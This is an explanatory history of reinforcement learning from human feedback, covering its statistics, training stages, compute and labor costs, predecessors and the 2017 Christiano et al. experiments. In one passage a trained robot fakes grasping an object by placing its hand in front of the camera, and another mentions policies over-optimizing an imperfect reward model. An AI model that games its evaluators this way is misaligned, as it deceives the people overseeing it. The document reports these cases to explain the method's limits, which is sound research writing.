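# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: its origins and what it cost

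## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what has to be paid for?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of which of its outputs is better. People compare outputs, a separate network learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns to produce outputs that this network rates highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind, applied the method to video games and simulated robots. Most people first encountered its results five years later in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

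Reinforcement learning is older and more general than reinforcement learning from human feedback. A program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy, and in this literature "the policy" usually means the system being trained. Games suit this kind of learning because they come with a score, which a task like answering an email well lacks.

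### Goals that are easier to judge than to specify

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. To reward the robot, a programmer must write a formula over its sensor readings, and nobody knows what formula identifies a well-scrambled egg. A rough formula often produces a robot that satisfies it but scrambles the eggs badly. The robot could instead imitate a human demonstration, but that fails when people cannot perform the task themselves, such as controlling a machine that has many joints and a body very different from ours. Even then, a person can watch the robot's attempt and say whether it went well.

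The method depends on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) state this assumption in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They note that checking a bare "yes" or "no" can be as hard as answering the question oneself, but that asking for an explanation with the answer usually makes checking easier than answering again. If evaluating were never easier, a company might as well pay people to write good answers and train on those instead of collecting judgments.

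Even cheap human judgments cost money, and reinforcement learning needs a great many of them. Christiano and colleagues considered it prohibitively expensive to have a person reward every action, because the systems they had in mind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead use human judgments to train a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an output. The reward model then supplies as many ratings as training requires, which makes the method affordable. However, the system then learns from predictions of human judgment, including any errors in them.

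### Pretraining and the three stages

For language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a model that has already learned a lot from text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who has built several open models, puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

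A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. In an example from Lambert's RLHF Book, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with governors, senators and scraps of what looks like a web page. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped. All training after pretraining is called post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that became standard, which was used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and has three stages.

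In **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, labelers (people paid to compare, rate or write outputs) write good answers to a set of prompts. The model trains on these answers as it did in pretraining, by predicting the next token. It learns the habit of answering, but because it trains only on good answers, it gets no direct information about which of its own answers are bad, or how bad they are.

**The reward model.** Labelers now read two or more outputs for the same prompt and mark which they prefer. Each judgment that one output is better than another is called a comparison, so ranking four outputs gives six comparisons. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number.

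To get from comparisons to numbers, researchers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If outputs A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. Then the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same answer, because only the difference counts. Chess ratings work in the same way, as Christiano and colleagues point out: the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

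Training uses the labelers' choices to infer the rewards. The network assigns rewards, and the formula turns them into a predicted probability. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labeler's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeler preferred A and 1.31 if the labeler preferred B. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average penalty over all comparisons.

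The formula assumes that a single number can measure how good an output is. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* says this assumption fits real people badly, because their preferences drift while they work, depend on how a question is framed, and are sometimes circular. Researchers still use the formula as an approximation that often works.

**Reinforcement learning.** The policy, which starts as the fine-tuned model, receives a prompt and writes an output. The reward model scores it. The training algorithm then changes the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely, and the cycle begins again with new prompts. The score alone would be a dangerous target, because a policy that trains hard enough against an imperfect reward model finds outputs that score well and read badly. Researchers call this over-optimization. The standard defence is a deduction from the reward, which Stiennon, Ouyang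 and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, write as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here x is the prompt and y the output. The first term, r(x, y), is the reward model's score. In the second, π(y | x) is the policy's current probability of producing that output, and π₀(y | x) is the fine-tuned model's probability of producing it before reinforcement learning began. If the policy has become ten times as likely to write the output, the logarithm is about 2.3 and the deduction is about 2.3 times β. The researchers choose β, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to its starting point but leaves it less room to raise the score. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the deduction is called the KL penalty.

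Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for it. It discourages the policy from settling on one kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are somewhat reliable.

Early work on language models updated the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced for robots and games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO works in rounds. In each round, the policy writes a batch of outputs, and another network, the value network, estimates what reward to expect. PPO then raises the probability of choices that led to more reward than estimated and lowers the probability of those that led to less. It goes over the same batch several times before drawing a new one, which reduces the sampling needed but risks a large change in a bad direction. To limit this risk,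 PPO stops crediting a change once the probability of a choice has moved by more than a set fraction in that round, typically 20%. This limit resets each round, whereas the KL penalty applies to the policy's total distance from the starting model.

Laboratories can repeat the second and third stages. As the policy changes, it produces outputs that the reward model was not trained on, so laboratories collect new comparisons of these outputs to update the reward model. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude were going through many rounds of training by 2026.

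### The costs

Leike and colleagues made low cost one of their requirements for the method. If training a system to do what its users intend cost more or gave worse performance than other training, developers would have a reason not to do it. The method's costs are labelers' time, quality control, compute and researchers' time.

Labelers write answers for supervised fine-tuning, compare outputs to train the reward model, and judge the finished system to check whether the training helped. This final evaluation is easy to overlook because its judgments never enter the training data. Comparing outputs is quicker than writing answers, but labelers still have to read everything, so comparisons cost more when the outputs are longer or more difficult.

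Quality control is the work needed to make the judgments usable. Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants with a test, wrote detailed instructions, trained the labelers they hired and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Stiennon and colleagues also checked throughout their project how often labelers agreed with the researchers. Some of the data a laboratory buys is never used to train a model. Lambert describes contracts in which the data arrives in weekly batches and the buyer expects to throw out a larger share of the early ones, while both sides are still working out what the instructions mean. Comparisons are also most useful when they concern outputs from the current model or a closely related one, so a laboratory cannot simply stockpile them.

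Compute means the arithmetic that chips perform, and papers of this period usually measure it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) defines the unit this way. It also gives the rule of thumb that a language model takes about 2 operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside the model) to read or write one token, and about 6 per parameter to train on one.

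By this rule, the third stage requires more computation per token than pretraining. PPO training typically involves four networks, according to *Jet-RL* (2026), a paper on making such training faster: the policy, the reward model, the value network, and a frozen copy of the starting model for the KL penalty. If all four are the same size, each sampled token takes 2 operations per parameter to generate, 6 for the other three networks to process, and 12 for one training pass over the policy and the value network. The total is 20 operations per parameter, compared with 6 in pretraining. The stage's total computation can still be small because it uses far fewer tokens. For a hypothetical model with a billion parameters, pretraining on 100 billion tokens would take about 7 petaflop/s-days, and reinforcement learning on 100 million sampled tokens would take about 0.02.

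But counting operations understates the cost of the third stage, because the laboratory pays for chips by the hour. On these figures, writing the outputs accounts for a tenth of the arithmetic, but *RLHFSpec* (2025), another paper on speeding up the process, reports that it takes up most of the running time. The policy must write its tokens one after another, while the other networks process a finished output in a single pass.

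A petaflop/s-day costs roughly $150 on a rented Nvidia H100, a common training chip. The H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in practice chips run well below their rating. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of the compute behind well-known AI systems, typically assumed a third. At that rate, one H100 needs about three days for a petaflop/s-day. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks spending on AI, uses about $2 an hour as the general price of renting one. The $150 figure is too low for work done in 2017 or 2020, because earlier chips did less for the money.

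Researchers' time is the hardest item to price. Papers often give the number of comparisons and sometimes the compute, but hardly ever the salary costs. Author lists are a poor substitute. The 2017 paper lists six authors and the InstructGPT paper lists twenty, but neither records how many months each person worked. The lists also leave out most of the people who built the software and ran the machines.

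### Inventing the method and using it

Some of this money went into developing the method. Researchers had to learn that comparisons were a workable kind of feedback, that a KL penalty helped, and which settings kept training stable, and they paid for the failed runs as well as the published ones. This was a one-time cost. Other laboratories could read the papers for free once they were published, though a new team still spends money learning to make the method work.

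The other costs recur each time the method is used. A new model needs comparisons of its own outputs, its own reinforcement learning run, and staff to supervise both. Compute per token grows in proportion to the model's size, but the cost of labeling does not, because a person takes as long to read a page from a large model as from a small one.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are hard to classify as costs of RLHF. Pretraining is by far the larger expense in the standard recipe, but a laboratory that wants a language model pays for it with or without RLHF, so it should be counted separately unless the prospect of RLHF was a reason to build the model. Supervised fine-tuning is the first of the three stages, but a developer can also use it alone. A broad count of RLHF's costs therefore includes supervised fine-tuning, starting with the first answer a labeler writes, while a narrow count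 starts with the first comparison.

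## Who tried learning from human judgments before 2017?

Christiano and colleagues list ten earlier works on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, published between 2011 and 2016, and describe their own contribution as scaling the idea up to deep neural networks and much harder tasks. The statistics behind the reward model are older still, and come from psychologists who wanted to measure things that have no physical unit.

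### Turning comparisons into scores

In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed a way to measure qualities such as the seriousness of a crime. People struggle to put a number on a crime, but they can usually say which of two is worse. Thurstone assumed that a person's impression of each crime varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve around a fixed average. If two crimes have averages far apart, nearly every judgment goes the same way, and if the averages are close, the judgments split. The split therefore reveals the distance. In the simplest version of the theory,

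P(A judged worse than B) = Φ(μ(A) − μ(B)),

where μ is the average impression, in suitable units, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If 84% of judgments put A above B, then A is one unit above B on the scale.

Bradley and Terry's 1952 formula replaces Φ with σ, a curve of nearly the same shape that is easier to calculate. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from the assumption that adding other options does not change the odds between two existing ones. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee three times out of four. Luce's rule gives tea a weight of 3 and coffee a weight of 1. If we add juice, also with a weight of 1, the person picks tea three times out of five, still three times as often as coffee. Writing each weight as the exponential of a reward turns this rule into the Bradley–Terry formula.

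In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the assumption that a single number can measure something's value back to a French logic textbook of 1662, by way of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. They add that a minority of economists consider preferences too hard to measure, because people also have preferences about their own preferences.

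Thurstone's method scores only the items that people have compared. A robot that is still learning keeps doing new things, so it needs a rule that can score behavior nobody has judged yet. Several early systems used rules based on features, which are numerical measurements of the situation.

### Training by approval and disapproval

The most direct approach is to have a person watch the system and reward it, as one would train a dog. In 2001 Charles Isbell and colleagues described Cobot, a program in the online chat world LambdaMOO that treated users' responses as reward. A practical problem was that the feedback dwindled over time, as MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

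*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a system that trains an agent from a person's feedback. The trainer watches the agent play and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. A linear model (a weighted sum of features) learns to predict the feedback that each possible action would get, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. This model is close to a reward model, but TAMER does not train a policy to maximize predicted reward over time, because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer has already taken long-term consequences into account.

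Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while the fastest-learning of the other programs Knox and Stone list cleared 5. But some of those programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, and most of the trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further.

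Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues wanted people with artificial arms to be able to adjust them without a technician. In their 2011 paper, *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, a user watched a simulated arm with the correct position drawn over it. Muscle signals recorded from an able-bodied person drove the arm. To train it, the user pressed keys for approval or disapproval, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm used the key presses directly as reward, without a model of the trainer.

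MacGlashan and colleagues questioned whether a trainer's key press means the same thing each time. They recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain squares. Everyone eventually watched the dog take the same mediocre route and rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 from people who had previously seen the dog behave badly, −18.3 from those who had seen it take this same route, and −10.8 from those who had seen it do well. The trainers were partly grading improvement, so a system that treats their feedback as a fixed score for an action will misinterpret it.

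This misreading changed how a real robot behaved. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train the robot to stay still when a ball was in view, giving it many rapid rewards. When they later rewarded it just once for staying still, TAMER treated this as a lower grade than before, and the robot drove off. Their own algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as a measure of how much better an action was than the robot's usual behavior, so any positive feedback strengthens the action. The robot learned five behaviors with COACH, such as following the ball, but its trainer was a co-author of the paper and had experience that an ordinary user would lack.

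### Asking which behavior is better

Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, in France, asked for comparisons instead of grades. They were working on swarms of small robots. Nobody could write a reward for a single robot when the goal concerned the whole swarm, or demonstrate the behavior by playing the part of one robot.

In the 2011 version, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, had a simulated robot show a complete run, which a judge ranked against its earlier runs. The program described each run by the fraction of time that the robot spent in different situations, which it identified by clustering its own sensor and motor readings. It then scored runs with a weighted sum,

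J(u) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … ,

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the fractions of time, and the program chose the weights w so that each preferred run scored higher than the runs it had beaten. The robot used this score to test new controllers on its own and showed the judge only the most promising one. It learned to reach the end of a maze after showing 39 runs on average, compared with 140 when it had no learned score to filter them.

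With *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) tried to make each question more informative. After a few comparisons, many sets of weights still fit the judge's answers. Under each of these sets, APRIL scores a candidate run and the best run so far, and takes the higher score. It estimates the average of these higher scores across the sets, then shows the judge the candidate with the highest average. About 15 comparisons were enough on two small simulated problems, driving a car out of a valley and setting drug doses for a cancer patient.

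These numbers are less impressive than they look because a short program, not a person, did the judging in both papers. It might, for example, prefer the run that got closer to the goal, and its judgments didn't vary with fatigue or second thoughts. The group later tested its approach on a physical robot, the small wheeled e-puck, as Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag describe in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*. A further version followed in 2014. Christiano and colleagues describe the tasks in the 2012 and 2014 papers as small discrete problems or continuous ones with four degrees of freedom.

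In Germany, Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and colleagues pointed out in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) that in many real problems no numerical reward is available, or designers make one up because the algorithm requires it. In medical planning, for instance, a designer would have to put a number on a patient's death. Their method compares actions instead of whole policies. From a given situation, it tries each action, follows the current policy to the end, and ranks the actions by their outcomes.

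Also in 2012, Aaron Wilson and colleagues designed a method that learns from judgments about which of two short stretches of behavior is better, as the 2017 paper's method would. Christiano and colleagues say they followed this design closely. But Wilson's group assumed that the judge had a target policy in mind, that a weighted sum of hand-coded features could express this policy, and that the judge's preferences reflected how close each stretch was to it. They also generated the judge's answers from the same statistical model they later fitted to those answers. Their experiments therefore could not show whether the method works with people, whose answers do not come from that model.

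### Learning from demonstrations instead

All of these researchers had an established alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000. An expert performs the task, and the program searches for a reward function that scores the expert's behavior higher than any policy it has produced so far. It then trains a new policy on that reward function and repeats the process.

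A demonstration contains much more information than a comparison. In the 2012 tests, inverse reinforcement learning found the best drug doses by its second round and solved the car problem after about seven, while APRIL needed about 15 comparisons for each. But any method based on demonstrations needs someone who can do the task well. Knox and Stone give the example of flying a simulated helicopter, which takes an expert. Lambert and colleagues remark that later writing on reinforcement learning from human feedback hardly mentions inverse reinforcement learning, even though both infer a reward from what people do. They attribute this to the path the engineering happened to take.

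### Why none of these systems scaled

| System | What the judge assessed | What the system learned | Task | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER, Knox and Stone, 2009 | Single moves or moments | A linear model of the trainer's feedback | Tetris; a car on a hill | About 25 minutes per Tetris trainer, with practice |
| Prosthetic arm, Pilarski and colleagues, 2011 | The arm's latest movements | A policy | Two joints | Under 10 minutes |
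| Maze robot, Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Whole runs | A linear score for runs | Eight sensors, two motors | None; a rule ranked the runs |
| APRIL, Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Whole runs | A linear score for runs | Two problems with one control each | None; a rule ranked the runs |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Pairs of short clips | An estimate of the judge's target policy | Simulated control problems | None; a model gave the answers |
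| COACH, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017 | The robot's latest actions | A policy | A wheeled robot with five actions | Under 2 minutes per behavior |

The time given for TAMER comes from Knox and Stone's instructions to Tetris trainers about what to expect. The studies in the table used very little human effort, which was enough only because the tasks were so small.

The prosthetic arm and COACH learned only while someone was there to give feedback. Christiano and colleagues rule out this approach for Atari video games. A good policy needs more than a thousand hours of play, and supervising even a thousand would take a full-time trainer about half a year for one training run on one game.

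The systems that did learn a general scoring rule used a simple one that depended on good features. A weighted sum has so few unknowns that a dozen or so comparisons can determine it, provided that the features already capture what matters. COACH's designers built their features by hand to detect a pink ball and an orange-topped cylinder in the camera image. Christiano and colleagues describe Akrour's features as hand-coded too, but in the 2011 and 2012 papers the program derived them from the robot's own data. Akrour and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that, with this approach, the number of situations grows exponentially as the program distinguishes them more finely. A video game's screen has far more to distinguish than the readings of eight infrared sensors.

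Comparing whole runs also uses people's time poorly. The judge has to watch an entire run but gives only a single answer, which doesn't show which part was good. Akrour and colleagues saw this problem and ended their 2011 paper by suggesting that an expert might like or dislike only a fragment of a run. Using clips of one or two seconds, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with, by their estimate, less than ten times as much human time. The estimate is rough because a program did the judging in Akrour's 2012 experiments.

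Better neural networks later removed some of these limits. In 2018 Garrett Warnell and colleagues replaced TAMER's linear model with a deep network. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) reports that the resulting agent outperformed the people who had trained it. Direct ratings could achieve more than the early experiments suggested, but still only on tasks that an agent could learn quickly.

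### Christiano's argument for expensive feedback

Paul Christiano came to the subject out of concern about advanced AI and began posting about it in 2015. By his later account, he already believed that the simplest plausible way to make AI systems do what people want was to train them to take actions that people rate highly, perhaps with other AI systems helping people evaluate those actions. The main alternative was to write down human values as a formula. He expected serious difficulties with his approach, since people can misjudge consequences and a capable system might do harm too quickly for anyone to correct it.

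Christiano recalls that most of the machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human evaluations would be impractical, so they had little interest in what might go wrong if it worked. He had a stake in the argument, but their objection was reasonable given the published results. In those experiments, people had given a few minutes of feedback on toy problems, or a program had stood in for them.

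Christiano thought the best reply would be a working system, which would show how much feedback the method needed and might persuade researchers to take the harder problems seriously. He was also interested in more ambitious schemes, in which AI systems help people judge work they could not assess alone. Those schemes also depend on learning from expensive feedback, so they could not be tested until someone had made the basic version work.

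### Translation and dialogue

Researchers were also starting to train language systems on human ratings, but the best-known examples came out after the 2017 paper. Julia Kreutzer and colleagues published two studies of machine translation in 2018. In one, they found that eBay users' five-star ratings of translations were too unreliable to improve the system. In the other, they collected ratings of 800 translations on a five-point scale and trained a model to predict them. Using its predictions as the reward raised the translation system's score by more than one point on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. They also found the ratings easier to learn from than pairwise comparisons, so it was not settled whether comparisons were the better choice for text.

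Natasha Jaques and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on recorded conversations with people. They inferred rewards from signs in the conversations, such as how positive the user's replies were, so they didn't need to ask for ratings. They were also early to use a KL penalty in dialogue.

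## What did the 2017 experiments show, and what did they cost?

Paul Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and at first considered an easier experiment than the one he published. A program would supply the feedback, as in several earlier studies, and the result would show that a system could learn from an amount of feedback that people could realistically give. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that using human feedback from the start would be more compelling. Feedback from a program would not have answered other researchers' doubts about the method.

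Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown worked on the project at OpenAI, then a nonprofit with about 55 staff, with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind. Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that OpenAI's safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third researcher about to join. Many of his colleagues were unsure that anyone could do concrete safety research yet. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blog post from the same month, he thought the work was urgent because researchers had put most of their effort into making systems predict and act, and it could become dangerous if their ability to specify complex goals fell too far behind.

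### How the system learned

The system that Christiano and colleagues built ran three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy played a game or moved a robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward. In the second, software cut pairs of clips from this behavior and sent them to a person to compare. The third trained the reward model on the comparisons collected so far and sent the updated model to the policy. None of the processes waited for the others, so the policy kept training while the person compared clips.

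Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The person could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the software discarded pairs marked "can't tell".

The reward model scored every moment of a clip, and the sum of these scores was the clip's reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. Labelers never had to point out which moments were good, because over many comparisons the reward model could learn this from the events that kept appearing in the preferred clips.

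Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless answers. Under the plain formula, a labeler would almost never choose a clip with a much lower reward, but real people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. The researchers therefore assumed that labelers answer at random 10% of the time, which changes a predicted probability P to 0.9P + 0.05. If the reward model gives a clip a 0.1% chance of winning a comparison and the labeler picks it anyway, the penalty for the wrong prediction falls from 6.9 to 3.0, so one mistake distorts the reward model much less.

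The researchers trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their predictions. The software drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, since people's answers about those pairs seemed likely to be the most informative.

Labelers made more comparisons early in training. On the Atari games, they made 500 comparisons of an untrained policy's behavior at the start, and the rate then fell gradually. The policy began by acting randomly, so there was no earlier model for a KL penalty to keep it close to.

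### Results on robots and games

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each task and game already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the policy and used only to measure how well it did. To remove indirect clues, they blacked out the score on the Atari screen and concealed the signals that mark a lost life or the end of a game. For comparison, they trained some policies on the true reward and others on the answers of a program that always chose the clip with more true reward.

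Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm did most of the labeling. The Atari instructions were to play the game for five minutes and then pick the clip in which "better things happen". On average, they took three to five seconds per comparison.

On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Human answers were usually between half as useful and just as useful as the program's. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human answers worked much better than the program's. Contractors on this task had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which was a useful hint for learning to move. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

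The Atari games were harder. Contractors made 5,500 comparisons for each game, and policies trained on these often did about as well as policies trained on 3,300 answers from the program. On Pong and BeamRider, a shooting game, 3,300 of the program's answers were enough to match or nearly match the results of training on the true reward. On Space Invaders and Breakout, policies trained on the program's answers improved a lot but never matched those trained on the true reward. On Qbert, where the player hops on blocks to change their color, the policy trained on human comparisons failed to get past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game may be too confusing to judge.

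On Enduro, a racing game, the algorithm learned better from human comparisons than from the true reward. The game rewards passing other cars, which a policy driving at random rarely does, so the true reward gave the algorithm little to learn from. Labelers favored any progress toward passing a car, and the policy could learn from that. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes the result as superhuman. But DQN, an older algorithm, did about as well with the true reward, so the human labels made up for a weakness in the researchers' chosen algorithm.

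The method was meant to teach goals that have no score, so the team also tried three new behaviors. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. In that time the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated practice, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, but it produced a much less elegant flip. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. The Enduro car learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background confused it.

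These results are weaker evidence about ordinary users than they may appear. According to the paper, its own authors gave the feedback for all three new behaviors, including the backflip, which Leike, Martic and Legg give as an example of what a non-expert can teach. An author also labeled two of the eight robot tasks because time was short. Each result on the standard tasks with human labels comes from a single training run, while the other results average three or five runs, so luck could explain part of the difference on any one task.

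One reviewer of the conference paper by Christiano and colleagues recommended accepting it because the problem was important and the experiments were well conducted. The reviewer also noted that the paper offered little theory and no guarantees.

### Which parts mattered

Christiano and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time to find out what each contributed, using the program's answers in place of people's. One of the worst failures came from collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, policies trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned only from a beginner's play, so labelers have to be available throughout training.

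Even continuous feedback fails when labelers cannot see what is wrong. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped labelers judge depth.

The experiments partly supported using comparisons instead of grades. On the robot tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons worked much better than one trained on the exact numerical reward of each clip, probably because those numbers varied so widely in size. On Atari, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. The researchers used comparisons mainly because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when grading them.

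Comparing short clips was much more useful than comparing single frames. A labeler needs a moment to understand any scene, so judging a short clip takes hardly longer than judging a still image and reveals more. Choosing the pairs on which the reward models disagreed did worse on some tasks than choosing pairs at random.

### The cost of an Atari run

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues estimate what one Atari run cost. They rented a machine with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80 graphics chip for about $700 a month. Training took about a day, so the compute cost about $25. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours, which adds about $36 at the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, for a total of about $61.

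The researchers concluded that reducing comparisons further would bring diminishing returns. Halving the comparisons would save $18, or about 30% of the total. Cutting them by nine-tenths would save $32, and a method that needed no labelers would still cost $25. Any method that reduced comparisons would also have to avoid using more compute, because an extra day of training costs as much as 3,400 comparisons.

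The big saving had already come from training a reward model at all. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, at 15 steps per second of play, so watching all of it at normal speed would take 926 hours. Judging every step separately, at the contractors' pace of 1,000 judgments an hour, would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. The table shows what each approach would cost at the minimum wage.

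| How people supply the reward for one Atari run | Human time | Labor cost at $7.25 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Compare 5,000 pairs of clips to train a reward model | 5 hours | $36 |
| Watch the whole run at normal speed, giving feedback continuously | 926 hours | About $6,700 |
| Judge each of the 50 million steps separately | 50,000 hours | About $362,500 |

With a reward model, people saw very little of the policy's play. The 5,500 comparisons for each game, each between two 25-step clips, covered at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the run.

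The version that Christiano and colleagues presented at the NIPS machine learning conference in December 2017 does not include the cost estimate or the claim about diminishing returns. The estimate is reasonable for repeating a single run already known to work, but it leaves out most of what the research cost.

The published Atari comparisons took 91 runs. For each of seven games, the researchers trained one policy on human labels, three on the true reward, and three on each of three amounts of simulated feedback. If each run cost $25, the compute would total about $2,300. The labor for the seven runs with human labels would cost about $280 at the minimum wage. These figures exclude the robot tasks, the experiments that changed parts of the design, and every run that failed.

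Managing the contractors also took time. They signed up for slots in a spreadsheet and could contact a member of the team on Slack when the labeling page ran out of clips. They worked at uneven rates, which Christiano and colleagues suggest is one reason human labels did worse than simulated ones on Atari. Progress on one robot task was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule. The footnote's estimate uses the minimum wage for labor and doesn't give the contractors' actual pay. It also leaves out the six authors' pay, although one day of a researcher's salary would have exceeded the $61.

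*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes an independent attempt to reproduce the 2017 paper, and gives some idea of the cost of failed runs. The programmer expected his side project to take three months, but it took eight. He spent about $850 on compute, enough for about 170 successful Pong runs at $5 each, and also had free use of his university's machines. Debugging took much longer than writing the code, and one mistake in how he scaled the rewards and image data held him up for a couple of months. Even settings that seemed to work on his simplest test succeeded in only one of three repeated runs. An experienced team would have made fewer beginner's mistakes, but the original researchers also had to find out whether the method could work at all.

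OpenAI made it easier for others to start by releasing a labeling interface, a reward model and an example agent. Apart from the agents, the system took fewer than 1,000 lines of code, according to OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback*. Still, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues report in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that researchers often use simulated feedback because studies with people are costly and complex. Wages of $36 a run would hardly deter a laboratory, so much of the burden probably lies in recruiting and supervising people.

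### Adding demonstrations

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), from the same two laboratories, tried to make better use of human time in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They identified two weaknesses in the 2017 method. A policy that starts by acting randomly may never reach the interesting parts of a game, which leaves people with nothing useful to compare. Comparisons also convey only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's work.

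Their solution was to first train the policy to imitate demonstrations by an expert game tester, who had recorded three to nine episodes of each game, or about 12 to 84 minutes of play. Labelers then compared clips of the policy's own behavior, and the policy trained on the resulting reward model to improve on what it had copied. The researchers also switched to a version of DQN. They used a single reward model and chose the pairs of clips at random, because using several models to choose the pairs had slowed training without improving it.

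The experiments covered nine games, including three that are especially hard to explore: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The fullest version used 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours at the study's rate of 750 an hour. A program made the comparisons in most of the experiments, and contractors made them in the rest.

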